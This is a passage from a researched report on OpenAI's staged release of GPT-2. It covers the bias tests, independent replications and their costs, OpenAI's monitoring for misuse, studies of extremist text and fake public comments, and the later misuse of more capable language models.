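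OpenAI suggested that these patterns could reflect both the training text and real crime statistics. For example, men made up 73% of people arrested in the United States in 2017. A model that reproduces this proportion may be accurate about arrests but still do harm if someone uses it to write about an individual.

OpenAI also gave GPT-2 the Bangla for "Every day I eat two bananas". The 774-million-parameter model usually answered in English or with a jumble of characters. The largest model produced Bangla and related languages more often, though still rarely in real words. This was the only clear difference between the two models. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* reports no statistically significant difference between them in the tests on gender, race and religion.

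That result gave OpenAI no reason to hold back the last model, but the tests could have missed a noticeable increase in bias over the previous model. With 100 continuations from each model, two proportions near one half have to differ by about 14 percentage points for the difference to be significant under the usual test.

In November OpenAI published a model card, a short document that accompanies a model and describes its limits and suitable uses. The format came from a paper by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues. OpenAI used its bias findings to write the card, which was meant to warn prospective users of GPT-2. The reviews did have an effect here, giving users of the last model better documentation than users of the first. But a warning about bias only helps people who want to avoid it, and doesn't stop anyone from deliberately generating abusive text.

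### Could a review have stopped a release?

OpenAI held three reviews after February and released a larger model after each. This does not prove that the reviews were for show, because the evidence might have favoured release every time. But some of it did not:

| Finding | What OpenAI concluded | What it released |
|---|---|---|
| August: readers found GPT-2's text almost as convincing as newspaper articles | More caution about releasing language models | 774 million parameters |
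| August: software could not detect the text reliably enough | Detection also needs human judgement and data about the accounts posting the text | 774 million parameters |
| November: the largest model was only slightly more convincing than the one already public | More inclined to release | 1.5 billion parameters |
| November: extremist groups could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda | Nothing specific about the release | 1.5 billion parameters |

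The November argument about the small gain is reasonable taken alone, because withholding a slightly more convincing model prevents little extra harm once people have one that is nearly as convincing. But the same argument should have counted against the August release. In Cornell's preliminary results, which OpenAI published that month, the 774-million-parameter model was already more convincing than the 355-million one and about as convincing as the largest. Those results rested on a few hand-picked texts per model, so OpenAI had reason not to trust them much. Still, the biggest measured step in persuasiveness came with the August release, which left little to withhold in November. OpenAI went ahead with that release despite saying that the evidence made it more cautious.

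This is a general problem with judging each stage against the one before. If every step is small enough to approve, a developer can end up releasing a model that it would not have released in one go. The risk of replication also favors release, because other laboratories get closer to building a similar model over time. Of the factors OpenAI listed in May, known misuse was the most likely to halt the process, but misuse is also the hardest to observe.

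The dates suggest that the reviews did not affect the timing much either. The August release came six days after the six-month mark OpenAI had set in February, and the November release came "in a few months", as OpenAI had said it would. Shevlane points out that timing was nearly the only thing OpenAI could adjust under this procedure. It could wait longer before releasing the next model, but it could not permit some uses of a published model and forbid others.

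OpenAI might well have withheld the largest model if someone had used the 774-million-parameter version in a public disinformation campaign. It had already withheld a model once and been widely ridiculed for it. Middlebury's finding was milder, since it concerned what extremists could do, not what they had done. It also applied to fine-tuning in general, so it was not specifically an argument against the largest model.

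But by November, stopping the release would have achieved much less than in February. Cameron, the senior OpenAI member, admitted to Shevlane that the number of similar models already available had contributed to the final release. Even if reviewers had found the largest model dangerous, they would have had to explain what OpenAI could still prevent by withholding it.

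## Independent replications and how long the barrier held

On 20 August 2019, OpenAI reported that it had talked to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet published a model of the largest size. Two days later, two students at Brown University published one.

Shevlane gives a rough description of a trained model as code plus data plus computing power. OpenAI had published GPT-2's design and some of the code, and anyone who wanted a copy had to supply the rest. Several groups did so in 2019, and most published at least part of what they made, which left less work for the next group.

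### Connor Leahy's copy

Connor Leahy was an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich who had taught himself machine learning in his spare time. He had never worked with a transformer or with TPUs, Google's machine learning chips. According to his *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), copying the largest GPT-2 took him about 200 hours, mostly in April and May 2019.

OpenAI's published code already contained the model's structure, which Leahy described to Shevlane as "basically 80% of what you need". He wrote the programs that read the data and trained the model, and he collected his own set of web pages from links on Reddit. He spent €600 to €800 of his own money on cloud services to build the dataset, test the code and run experiments.

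The training itself would have cost Leahy far more, about $43,000 by his estimate, but Google provided the computing free through its TensorFlow Research Cloud, which lent TPUs to researchers and start-ups. Leahy had got access without saying what he planned to do. The TPUs he first received had too little memory for a model of this size, and he had nearly given up when the Google team emailed to ask how he was finding the hardware. He mentioned that he had been trying to make GPT-2 but would need a full "pod", a large cluster of TPUs, and they offered him one. He did the final training in about a week on a pod that he believed was more powerful than OpenAI's own machine.

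Leahy, a student in Munich, announced the result on 6 June 2019 and said he would publish the model on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. He immediately published his code, two smaller models, and instructions for rebuilding the dataset. One of these models was slightly larger than the 355-million-parameter model OpenAI had released in May, so for a while it was the largest GPT-2 anyone could download.

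### The same size, but much worse

Within a week Leahy learned that his largest model was a poor copy. OpenAI helped him measure it, and he published the perplexities in his *Addendum* (2019):

| Test | GPT-2 | Leahy's model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 (Wikipedia articles) | 18.67 | 43.79 | 2.3 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a long passage) | 8.63 | 109.47 | 12.7 |
| Penn Treebank (newspaper articles) | 36.51 | 202.29 | 5.5 |

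Lower scores are better, so Leahy's model was worse on every test, and on LAMBADA it did not match the best system before GPT-2. Leahy doubted that his model was as dangerous as even the smallest GPT-2, which anyone had been able to download since February.

He hadn't noticed because his measurements were faulty. He had let training texts get mixed in with the test texts, and a model looks better than it is when it has been trained on some of the test material. The samples he published came from a version about halfway through training. His hardware matched OpenAI's and he had kept his code close to the published description, so he assumed the quality would be the same. He explained that he had become nervous once he realised what he might have, and had rushed the announcement.

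The number of parameters fixes how many values training can adjust, but the quality of the model depends on the values that training arrives at. OpenAI's paper left out a good deal about how it had trained GPT-2, and Leahy had to guess. His setup probably differed in at least four ways:

- His web pages were newer than OpenAI's, and he extracted the text from them with different software.
- He chose to favour long texts. For 70% of the training input, he used only texts of at least 512 tokens (words or fragments of words).
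- He used a different optimiser, the procedure that decides how far to shift each parameter after an error. The usual one, Adam, keeps two extra running figures for every parameter, or about three billion for a model of this size, and he couldn't fit them into the TPUs' memory. He used a more economical one called Adafactor.
- He did not know how OpenAI had varied the size of the shifts over the course of training, or how it had used dropout, which means switching off random parts of the network during training so that it does not rely too heavily on any of them.

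It is unclear which of these weakened Leahy's model. Leahy thought he had found the faults and that they were easy to fix. Rowan Zellers, who led the work on the fake-news model Grover, told Shevlane that Leahy had got nearly everything right but had trained on too little data and probably missed some important optimiser settings. Zellers suspected that with another month and more money for data, Leahy would have produced a far better model.

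An assistant professor at New York University had told the press that one person with enough computing power could reproduce GPT-2 in a month or two. Leahy's attempt nearly tested that claim, and after two months he had a model of the right size that wrote badly. So the details OpenAI withheld did slow him down, though they seem unlikely to have done so for long.

### Why Leahy did not publish it

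Leahy had assumed that OpenAI was hoarding information out of corporate greed. He emailed the company when he made his announcement, and by the next day he was on a call with Jack Clark and some of the GPT-2 paper's authors. Clark discussed misuse in more detail than OpenAI's February post had, and talked about the Russian disinformation campaign on social media during the annexation of Crimea. Leahy found the people at OpenAI friendly and much like himself. He took the danger more seriously afterwards, but he still meant to publish.

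Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose work Leahy admired, changed Leahy's mind. Shlegeris did not think publishing this model would do much direct harm, because a program that makes it easier to produce babble is a small risk compared with the far more powerful systems of the future. He was concerned with how researchers would behave when those systems arrived. If laboratories feel they must rush out whatever they build, they will not take the time to find out whether it is safe. He saw OpenAI's delay as an early attempt to make caution normal.

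Leahy agreed completely, and on 13 June he announced that he would not release the model. He told Shevlane that he wanted researchers to be able to say they were unsure how dangerous their work was and would like more time, without anyone mocking them. He described the existing norm as "publish everything or we will make fun of you" and felt he had been part of the problem. He also saw a small chance that GPT-2 would become a case study, and he did not want to be the famous example of the first person who refused to cooperate.

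By then Leahy also knew that his model was weak. He said at the time that the bad results had, if anything, pushed him towards releasing it, since most of the safety worries no longer applied. If so, he didn't withhold it to avoid embarrassment. In his *Addendum* he wrote that there was still a practical reason to hold back, because someone could continue training from his weights and reach a good model with less computing. He accepted that withholding the model was mostly symbolic.

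Leahy's argument for cooperating does not depend on whether GPT-2 was dangerous, so researchers who disagree about the danger can still respect a request for time. But a laboratory with purely commercial reasons for secrecy could make the same request and expect the same respect. The argument is easier to accept for a delay of some months than for a permanent refusal to release a model.

Leahy's restraint probably prevented very little misuse, because the model wrote so badly. But if the model had been good and he had kept to his plan, anyone could have downloaded an equivalent of the largest GPT-2 on 1 July, 137 days after the announcement. OpenAI kept its lead through June partly because Leahy, a student, had made some mistakes in his training setup and was willing to listen.

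### OpenGPT-2

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen were master's students at Brown University with no earlier experience of language modelling. On 22 August 2019 they published the weights of a model with 1.5 billion parameters and a web page where anyone could try it. *OpenGPT-2*, the post they wrote with colleagues, has the subtitle "We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too".

The students had much less to build than Leahy because the Grover team had published its training code in May, and Grover had the same general design as GPT-2. They changed the code so that the model learned to continue any web text instead of news articles with headlines and addresses attached. They kept nearly all of Grover's training settings, which the Grover team had already shown to work at this size. Leahy had no such tested settings to use.

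For the data they followed the short description in OpenAI's paper, starting from a program that someone else had already written to rebuild the collection:

1. They took every link in an archive of Reddit posts that had more than three upvotes.
2. They dropped videos, PDFs and other files unlikely to contain usable text, and all of Wikipedia, because many tests of language models use it.
3. They extracted the text of the remaining pages and kept the English ones.
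4. They compared documents by their overlapping runs of five words or so and removed near-duplicates.
5. They removed anything under 128 tokens, since very short pages tended to be poor.

The students could not tell whether OpenAI had filtered its pages in the same way. In May, OpenAI published part of its training text, which contained documents as short as 40 tokens, but by then the students had already built their collection. They also published the collection, as OpenWebTextCorpus.

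Google's TensorFlow Research Cloud again supplied the computing. Gokaslan and Cohen had first applied through its website without success, and then found someone at Brown who knew the head of the programme. Gokaslan and colleagues valued the computing for one training run at about $50,000. Howard had estimated $100,000 in February, but he had doubled his figure to allow for trial and error. The students also went through a lot of trial and error, training ten models with computing worth about $500,000 in all, and the first turned out to be the best. They quoted the larger sum in their post, but removed it as misleading after a reader remarked that the post's claim "you can too" apparently meant anyone with a spare $500,000. Gokaslan told Shevlane that a patient person could train one such model for under $10,000 by using slower hardware for more than a month.

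Both sums are defensible. Nine of the ten runs were unnecessary in hindsight, but the students needed at least some of them to learn that the first was good. Leahy had trained his largest model only once and could not tell that he should try again.

Gokaslan and colleagues reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most tests. Shevlane describes the same results as generally a little worse than the largest GPT-2's but better than the 774-million-parameter model's. The developers took these measurements themselves, and Leahy's experience is a reason not to rely too heavily on such measurements. But the Brown results are at least plausible, since the students had borrowed a training setup that already worked. Although not quite as good as GPT-2, OpenGPT-2 was probably a reasonable substitute for anyone who wanted to generate text in bulk.

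The students gave two reasons for publishing. OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being hard to copy, and they had shown that it wasn't, so presumably many others could copy it too. They also considered large language models the best available tool for detecting the text that such models write. They could also cite OpenAI's finding, reported that week, that the 774-million-parameter model was about as good at producing convincing fake news as the largest. If that was right, their release would add little to the danger.

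Gokaslan and Cohen did not tell OpenAI's policy team what they planned to release, so OpenAI had no chance to talk them out of it. By contrast, OpenAI called Leahy within a day of his announcing his plans. The two students had emailed technical questions several times to researchers who wrote the GPT-2 paper, but got no answer. Someone at OpenAI might have learned of the Brown project by answering those emails, though there is no particular reason to think the students would have changed their minds.

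### Larger models, and groups that waited

By the autumn of 2019 several organisations had models as large as GPT-2 or larger. Their sizes matter less to the success of the delay than whether other people could download them:

| Model | Developer | Parameters | First reported (2019) | Weights public before 5 November? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grover, largest version | University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI | about 1.5 billion | May | Yes, from September; earlier by email to researchers |
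| Leahy's copy | Connor Leahy | 1.5 billion | June | No |
| Unnamed model for a study of detection | Facebook and Harvard | 1.4 billion | June | No |
| Megatron | NVIDIA | 8.3 billion | August | No, but the training code was public |
| OpenGPT-2 | Brown University | 1.5 billion | August | Yes |
| CTRL | Salesforce | 1.6 billion | September | Yes |
| T5 | Google | up to 11 billion | October | Yes |

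T5 was by far the largest public model on the list, but it was a less obvious replacement for GPT-2 because Google had trained it mainly to turn one text into another, such as an article into a summary, rather than to continue a text from an opening line.

CTRL, from the business-software company Salesforce, was a closer rival to GPT-2 and in one respect a better tool for misuse. Researchers had often pointed out that GPT-2 was hard to steer, which made it harder to use for spreading a particular message. CTRL let users specify the kind of text they wanted, including text in the style of a Reddit forum on conspiracy theories. When Salesforce published the model, it asked people not to use it for violence, hate and various other harms, and acknowledged in its paper that the request had no legal force.

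NVIDIA published everything needed to train a very large model but withheld the trained weights. Cameron, the senior OpenAI member, told Shevlane that NVIDIA did this to avoid bad publicity after OpenAI's warnings about GPT-2. Publishing the code served NVIDIA's commercial interest anyway, because people who train large models have to buy or rent chips. Gokaslan thought that with this code and enough money, a high-school student could train a model like GPT-2.

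Other groups deliberately waited for OpenAI. Hugging Face, which was otherwise very open with its research, trained its own version of GPT-2 soon after the announcement and wrote in May that it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. An employee told Shevlane that the company had borrowed so much from GPT-2 that publishing first would have been unfair, and that it expected OpenAI to release the model soon anyway. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, thought the danger of fake news was exaggerated but still published only a 345-million-parameter version of its model, out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the question.

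Courtesy or fear of bad press was enough reason for these groups to wait, even if they didn't believe GPT-2 was dangerous. Shevlane suggests that companies also found it easier to hold back because they review papers before publication and can block them, while universities have little power to stop their researchers. A delay fails if even one capable group declines to take part, and nearly 500 organisations had papers accepted at the ICML conference in 2020. Salesforce, a company that could have blocked a release, was an exception. It published after consulting the Partnership on AI but not OpenAI.

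Waiting also became harder to justify as other groups released their models. The Grover team published its largest model in September on the grounds that several other large models were already public, and Cameron admitted to Shevlane that the spread of such models was part of the reason for OpenAI's final release. By then, each group could fairly say that its own release made little difference.

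### How long OpenAI was alone

OpenAI withheld the largest GPT-2 for 264 days, starting on 14 February. A model of comparable quality became publicly available for download on 22 August, 189 days (about 72%) into the delay and 75 days before OpenAI published its own.

Other ways of counting give somewhat different answers. Shevlane estimates that about four to seven months passed before a malicious person could have downloaded something similar. The lower figure makes sense if Grover counts, since Zellers was emailing its largest version to researchers after only a quick check of who they were. Someone who did not trust the students' measurements could instead count up to CTRL's release in September.

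These figures apply to people who needed a finished model. Organisations with money and engineers could train their own, and more than five had done so by August. OpenAI conceded in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that keeping the last model secret would not stop motivated groups from replicating it, because the company had already described GPT-2 and released the smaller versions. How much the delay achieved therefore depends on whether people who could not train a model themselves would have used the largest GPT-2 to do harm.

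Lipton had predicted in February that any of tens of laboratories could do similar work within a month or two. He was roughly right about the speed, since the Grover team started in April and finished in late May. But he had not allowed for how many of them would withhold their largest models. Howard's safer guess of at least a couple of months held up well.

### Did withholding GPT-2 provoke the copies?

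Jack Clark came to think that the delay had partly backfired. Looking back on GPT-2 after five years in a 2024 issue of his newsletter, *Import AI 375*, he wrote that OpenAI had mostly "spurred a greater interest" in building and publishing equivalents, such as CTRL, OpenGPT-2 and Grover. He suspected that fewer would have appeared if OpenAI had simply released the model, because people would have felt less need to prove the lab wrong.

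Leahy, whom Clark did not name, fits this explanation best. He told Shevlane that OpenAI had turned GPT-2 into a myth, that putting something off limits makes it more enticing to a person like him, and that it was "much cooler to do something scary". The other main reason for his replication, he said, was free computing from Google, without which he would not have had a model.

OpenAI's decision to withhold the model also motivated the Brown students, though they are a less clear example. Gokaslan and colleagues opened their post by saying that they were replicating the largest model because OpenAI had not released it, and that they wanted others to be able to build on it. They also wanted to show that OpenAI's release strategy did not work. If the weights had been public, they would have had neither reason to spend months on a copy.

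For Zellers, who built Grover, the main problem was access, because OpenAI had not offered him what he needed for his research. He openly criticised OpenAI's approach but followed it for several months by withholding his largest model, which suggests he was not set on proving OpenAI wrong. He might well have built Grover even if he had had GPT-2, because he wanted a model that could write a news article from a given headline and web address.

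CTRL looks like the weakest of Clark's examples. Salesforce wanted a model that users could control, unlike GPT-2. Salesforce defended publication by arguing that other scientists should be able to reproduce its results and that defenders need the same tools as attackers. It also argued that voluntary moratoriums by scientists could not govern misuse, which seems to be a response to OpenAI. The delay may have affected how Salesforce justified the release, but there is little sign that it prompted the research.

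Clark's account leaves out the companies that sold the computing. Leahy, the Brown students, the Grover team and Salesforce all trained their models on Google's cloud. Gokaslan told Shevlane that Google wanted researchers to publish work on models like GPT-2 because, for a time, its TPUs were by far the easiest way to train them. Code written for one kind of chip takes effort to move to another, so people who built on that work would probably keep using Google's chips. NVIDIA then published Megatron's code, which made it easier to train such models on its own chips. This rivalry would have existed even if GPT-2 had been public from the start. Google's staff helped the Brown students but asked them to release their model quietly, because the attention Leahy got had made the staff nervous about headlines on Google giving away dangerous computing.

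Clark is almost certainly right that an open release would have led to fewer copies, since hardly anyone would spend $50,000 to reproduce a file they could download. But this doesn't show that withholding the model gave more people access to it. With an open release in February, everyone would have had GPT-2 on the first day. The copies could at most shorten the delay, and the first good public one came after six months.

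The delay would have backfired more seriously if it had led people to build larger models that they would not have built otherwise. There is little evidence that it did. NVIDIA had a commercial reason to build them because it sold chips, and Google had its own long-running research on language models. The delay also discouraged some releases, as with Hugging Face and AI21, and those should be weighed against the ones it provoked.

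Two issues later, Clark wrote about a voice-cloning system that Microsoft had decided not to release. He observed that a technology sometimes spreads more because its makers show that it is possible than because they share it. Howard had said the same about GPT-2 within a day of the announcement. This seems to explain the replications better than defiance does, but it is an objection to publicising a model, and OpenAI would have publicised GPT-2 whether or not it released the weights.

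### What a copy costs now

If Google had not given away computing, the cost would have kept most individuals from replicating GPT-2 for longer. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, has spent several years finding out how cheaply he can match GPT-2, and his results give a rough estimate of that extra delay.

*Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* (Karpathy, 2026) puts the original cost of training GPT-2 at about $43,000, for 32 TPU units running for 168 hours at $8 an hour each. This is an outsider's estimate, based on a 2019 Reddit thread and a page on Hugging Face's website. Leahy gave the same figure for his own computing, and the two may not be independent.

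| Date | Approximate cost | Training time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $43,000 | 168 hours | The original 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 |
| July 2024 | $672 | 24 hours | A model of the same size |
| October 2025 | $288 | 12 hours | Slightly better than GPT-2 |
| 29 January 2026 | $73 | 3.04 hours | Better than GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests |
| 4 March 2026 | $48 | 2.02 hours | The same |
| 14 March 2026 | $40 | 1.65 hours | The same |

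All the later runs used a single rented machine with eight NVIDIA H100 processors. The 2024 run used Karpathy's program llm.c, and he warned that he had not tested the result comprehensively, according to Best of AI's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024). The remaining runs used its successor, nanochat. Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, reported the 12-hour figure at about $24 an hour, and Karpathy's own *nanochat* page lists the early March record. The last run's time comes from RepoPilot, a site that summarises software projects, and its $40 cost assumes the same hourly price.

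Karpathy credits the savings to better chips, software, training methods and data. His target also changed. In 2024 he trained a model of GPT-2's size, while the nanochat models only have to beat GPT-2's combined score on 22 tests. Most of those tests have little to do with writing a page of believable prose, so they can't show whether a $48 model writes better or worse than GPT-2.

Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's summary that the cost fell 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. The rate was uneven. The cost fell about 64-fold from February 2019 to July 2024, or 2.2-fold a year, and then another ninefold in about eighteen months, with the easier target and a public leaderboard on which programmers competed to beat the record.

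Karpathy's average, a 2.5-fold fall in price each year, is still good enough for a rough calculation. For somebody in 2019 with $1,000 to spend on a model that cost $50,000 to train, the price would have to fall by a factor of 50. That would take ln 50 ÷ ln 2.5, or about 4.3 years, until mid-2023. Over the 264 days of OpenAI's delay, the same trend would have lowered the price only to about $26,000. Gokaslan and Cohen did not have that much to spend, and they published their model after six months because Google paid for it.

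Clark estimated in 2024 that the cost of training GPT-2 had fallen from $50,000 to about $250, and concluded that nobody can control a technology that becomes more than a hundred times cheaper in half a decade. Karpathy's run that July cost $672, so Clark's estimate was a little lower than anyone had demonstrated. His conclusion seems right for a developer that hopes to withhold a model permanently. It applies less to a nine-month delay, during which the price of a copy roughly halved and most people still could not have afforded one.

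## The search for misuse during and after the delay

The delay could prevent misuse only if some of the people who could not build their own GPT-2 actually wanted to misuse it. OpenAI spent much of the nine months looking for such people. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, it divided them into three tiers by skill and resources:

| Tier | Who belongs to it | What OpenAI expected |
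|---|---|---|
| Low | People with little skill or money, acting out of ideology or curiosity | Crude abuse, like that of the Twitter users who goaded Microsoft's chatbot Tay into offensive posts |
| Middle | People with moderate programming skills who are willing to build a harmful product | Tools for web spam, fake news articles or automated social media accounts |
| Top | "Advanced persistent threats": skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as those that states sponsor | The most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse GPT-2, and the hardest to observe |

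OpenAI's staff watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements, because people often plan online abuse openly there. They also talked to security experts and policymakers in defence and intelligence. OpenAI did not name the forums, so outsiders cannot judge how well it monitored them.

People on these forums did discuss misusing GPT-2 after the February announcement. OpenAI attributed this to the press coverage, which would mean that its own announcement had caused much of the interest it was monitoring. The discussion had faded by the time OpenAI released the second model in May. The people involved understood little about machine learning. A few announced explicit plans, but OpenAI saw no sign that they had the skill or resources to carry them out, and it found no clear case of anyone sharing malicious code. By November it had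 also seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but again found no code or documentation.

More capable programmers had built and openly shared tools that connected GPT-2 to Reddit and the chat service Discord. Such a tool can run a joke account or a network of fake ones. The tools worried OpenAI because many malicious groups organise on such services, but it thought these groups would need a long time to turn the tools into a working operation.

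### What the monitoring could not show

OpenAI had almost no way of watching the top tier, which it considered the most dangerous, because state agencies don't discuss their plans on public forums. OpenAI wrote that it could not devote significant resources to such groups, and that governments and specialist companies were better equipped to track them. It knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, some perhaps only to test defences, but it did not say which governments or what they had tried.

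A rough calculation with invented figures shows how little OpenAI could conclude about misuse by states. Suppose that, before anyone looked, the chance of misuse was 20% for amateurs and 20% for states, and that monitoring would detect misuse by amateurs 80% of the time but by states only 5% of the time. If monitoring then finds nothing, the chance of misuse falls to about 5% for amateurs but only to about 19% for states.

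Amateurs could also escape notice by keeping quiet. GPT-2's text carries no label, OpenAI considered its own detector too inaccurate to use alone, and a downloaded copy of the model sends nothing back to OpenAI. In November OpenAI wrote that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", and acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats. That fairly described what OpenAI had seen, but it did not establish that nobody had misused the model.

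OpenAI also concluded that its staged release would mainly affect the low and middle tiers, the same people the monitoring had found unprepared. As far as OpenAI could tell, then, the delay mostly kept GPT-2 from people who were unlikely to misuse it soon. OpenAI could fairly reply that it did not know this in February. It wrote that the threat from less skilled misusers was less immediate than it had thought, which is useful to learn before a release.

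### What extremists could have done

Middlebury's researchers studied what a group could achieve with GPT-2. They worried less about fake news than about comments. Extremists often try to overwhelm the conversation under a popular video or post, and the text they use may only need to be roughly on topic.

The researchers fine-tuned four versions of GPT-2, one each on white-supremacist, Marxist-Leninist, anarchist and jihadist writing, and collected about 50 texts from each. To check whether a version kept to its ideology, they identified the most distinctive words in its output and used software to group the texts by topic. The versions quickly picked up the vocabulary of their sources, and the texts fell into fairly clear ideological groups. But the versions sometimes strayed from their ideologies. The white-supremacist version attacked Christianity for several lines before going back to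 attacking Islam, apparently because one of its sources had set out arguments against Christianity to refute them.

These measures can show that a text resembles its source, but not that it would persuade anyone. The researchers were still planning a survey on whether experts and other readers could tell the fake extremist texts from real ones. They also did not look for groups already using GPT-2 to write such texts.

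They also found, more encouragingly, that Grover's detector almost never mistook human writing for a machine's, though it missed most of the output of the fine-tuned versions. An investigator could therefore run it on everything from one account or network and become suspicious if it flagged even one or two per cent.

This only works if false alarms are very rare. Suppose the detector flags 2% of machine-written texts, so that an account with 1,000 machine-written posts gets about 20 flags. If it wrongly flags one human text in 1,000, a human account with as many posts would get about one flag, and the difference would be obvious. If it wrongly flags one in 50, both accounts would get about 20 flags, even though the detector is 98% accurate on human writing. Middlebury's sample was too small to establish how often false alarms would occur in practice.

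Two of the researchers later tested GPT-3, a much larger model that OpenAI introduced in 2020 and offered only through its own servers. McGuffie and Newhouse (2020), in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, found it significantly better than GPT-2 at producing extremist text. They considered OpenAI's safeguards strong and worried more about unregulated copies. The largest GPT-2, though weaker, was by then available to anyone without safeguards.

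### A thousand comments on Medicaid

Probably the best-documented attempt to pass off GPT-2's writing as human was an experiment by Max Weiss, a Harvard undergraduate. When a US federal agency proposes a rule, it has to invite public comments and consider the relevant ones. In 2017, bots produced more than 21 million of the 22 million comments the Federal Communications Commission received on internet regulation by swapping words in template sentences. Researchers could identify these comments afterwards because they shared a structure, but a language model can write comments without a template.

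Weiss had noticed how much effort advocacy groups put into collecting good comments, and wanted agencies to understand how easily someone could swamp them, according to Harvard Gazette's *Why an undergrad flooded government websites with bot comments* (2020). He chose a consultation on Idaho's plan to change Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* describes how he fine-tuned GPT-2 on comments about similar proposals, and how his program submitted 1,001 generated comments between 26 and 30 October 2019. They made up 55% of the 1,810 comments the government received.

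Some of the comments GPT-2 generated described invented experiences, such as helping families in Idaho for over 35 years as a social worker. The people Weiss surveyed could not tell the submitted comments from real ones. When the consultation closed, he withdrew his comments and gave the agency a list of them.

Weiss used only the smallest version of GPT-2 and sent his last comment six days before OpenAI released the largest, so withholding the larger weights made no difference to him. A malicious person could have done the same at any time since February. OpenAI's forum monitoring was also unlikely to find someone like Weiss, who had no reason to visit those forums. More than half of the comments in a government consultation had just come from GPT-2 when OpenAI wrote on 5 November that it had seen no instances of misuse.

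Weiss had to select usable comments from GPT-2's output himself. He read 2,082 of the 179,034 comments it produced and kept 48% of those he read. OpenAI had reported a similar success rate for the largest model on familiar subjects, but Weiss's texts were much shorter and his version of the model had to write about only one subject. He found the selection fairly quick, but someone who wanted a million comments would have had to skip it and accept a lot of irrelevant or incoherent text.

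The website's weak defenses mattered at least as much. It did not ask visitors to prove that they were human. It apparently blocked Weiss's computer after 897 comments, but he sent the rest through other addresses without further obstacle. Weiss recommended testing whether visitors are human, which would stop many automated submissions no matter how well a model writes. Crude text had already got through in enormous quantities during the 2017 campaigns, so GPT-2 mainly made the fakes harder to find later.

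### Suspicious scientific papers

Another possible case came from scientific publishing. In *Tortured phrases*, Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021) collected papers that used bizarre versions of standard terms, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for artificial intelligence. Many had appeared in one journal, *Microprocessors and Microsystems*. The researchers suspected that authors had used advanced language models, so they ran a GPT-2 detector on the abstracts of 389 papers that the journal had accepted in under 30 days. The detector gave 81% of them a score of at least 0.9 out of 1 for being machine-written. Among about 139,000 abstracts from the journal's publisher, Elsevier, only 3% scored that high.

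But the detector also gave high scores to text altered by other software. The researchers took 50 abstracts from well-edited mathematics journals, all of which scored below 0.9, and put them through Google Translate into Chinese and back. Afterwards, 20% scored 0.9 or more. One of the suspect papers, on heart-valve patients, contained a garbled version of a passage from an article about a water-leak detector. The original passage scored under 4%, and the garbled version 88%.

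The odd phrases suggest a different kind of program from GPT-2. One of the papers contained "irregular timberland" in place of "random forest", the name of a common statistical method. GPT-2 favours likely words, and in a computing paper the likely word after "random" is often "forest", so it would be unlikely to write "irregular timberland". A program that replaces each word with a synonym would easily produce such a phrase. Cabanac's *Decontamination of the scientific literature* (2022) describes the practice as paraphrasing to avoid plagiarism checks. Some authors may still have used GPT-2, but Cabanac and colleagues acknowledged that they had no definitive proof.

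### What became of the four predictions

If the delay had held back many misusers, reports of misuse should have appeared in the months after the final release. Those months are a better test than the delay itself, though still an imperfect one because nobody was tracking the downloaded copies. In 2024, Clark wrote that all four misuses OpenAI had predicted did happen, but mostly with significantly better systems that came out far later, and he cited no case involving GPT-2.

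OpenAI could see how its customers used GPT-3 because the model ran on its servers, and by March 2022 it had stopped hundreds of attempts at misuse. Spam was among the first kinds to appear. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) lists some that OpenAI's plans had not focused on, including advertising for dubious medical products and role-playing of racist fantasies. OpenAI had at first limited the length of GPT-3's output because earlier propagandists had written long articles by hand. It found that the limits had little effect on how often people broke its rules, and came to think that short posts promoting misleading content might be a greater danger than long articles, although the GPT-2 samples that had caused the most alarm in 2019 were page-long news stories.

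Evidence of propaganda took longer to appear. In January 2023, six researchers, two of them from OpenAI's policy staff, were still predicting that language models "will be useful for propagandists", as Bloomberg Law reported in *ChatGPT Poses Propaganda and Hacking Risks, Researchers Say* (2023). About a year later, OpenAI began publishing reports on the operations it had shut down, so part of the apparent rise in misuse since then reflects better records.

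By 2025 there were clear examples of misleading articles. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes a Chinese operation that used ChatGPT to write long articles and placed them in mainstream Latin American media. An Iranian operation later placed almost 100 articles under the names of fake journalists, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

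Fake social media posts also became common enough to appear regularly in such reports. OpenAI's June 2025 report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* described a case of comment spamming that apparently came from the Philippines. A year later, OpenAI banned accounts, probably from China, that had generated comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity bills (*PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*).

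Impersonation and phishing have largely become tools of fraud and espionage. Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, reported a bot for romance scams and services that used AI to create false identities. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and less obviously the work of non-native speakers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports a case well beyond anything OpenAI described in 2019, in which a Russian espionage group used Claude to automate most of a phishing operation, from preparing the websites to checking which victims had fallen for the messages.

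All four predictions came true, but with models far more capable than GPT-2 and, judging by these reports, about three to seven years after OpenAI made them. Nearly all of the evidence concerns models that run on their developers' servers, where staff can inspect what users do, so it would not include someone who quietly used a downloaded GPT-2 for spam in 2020.

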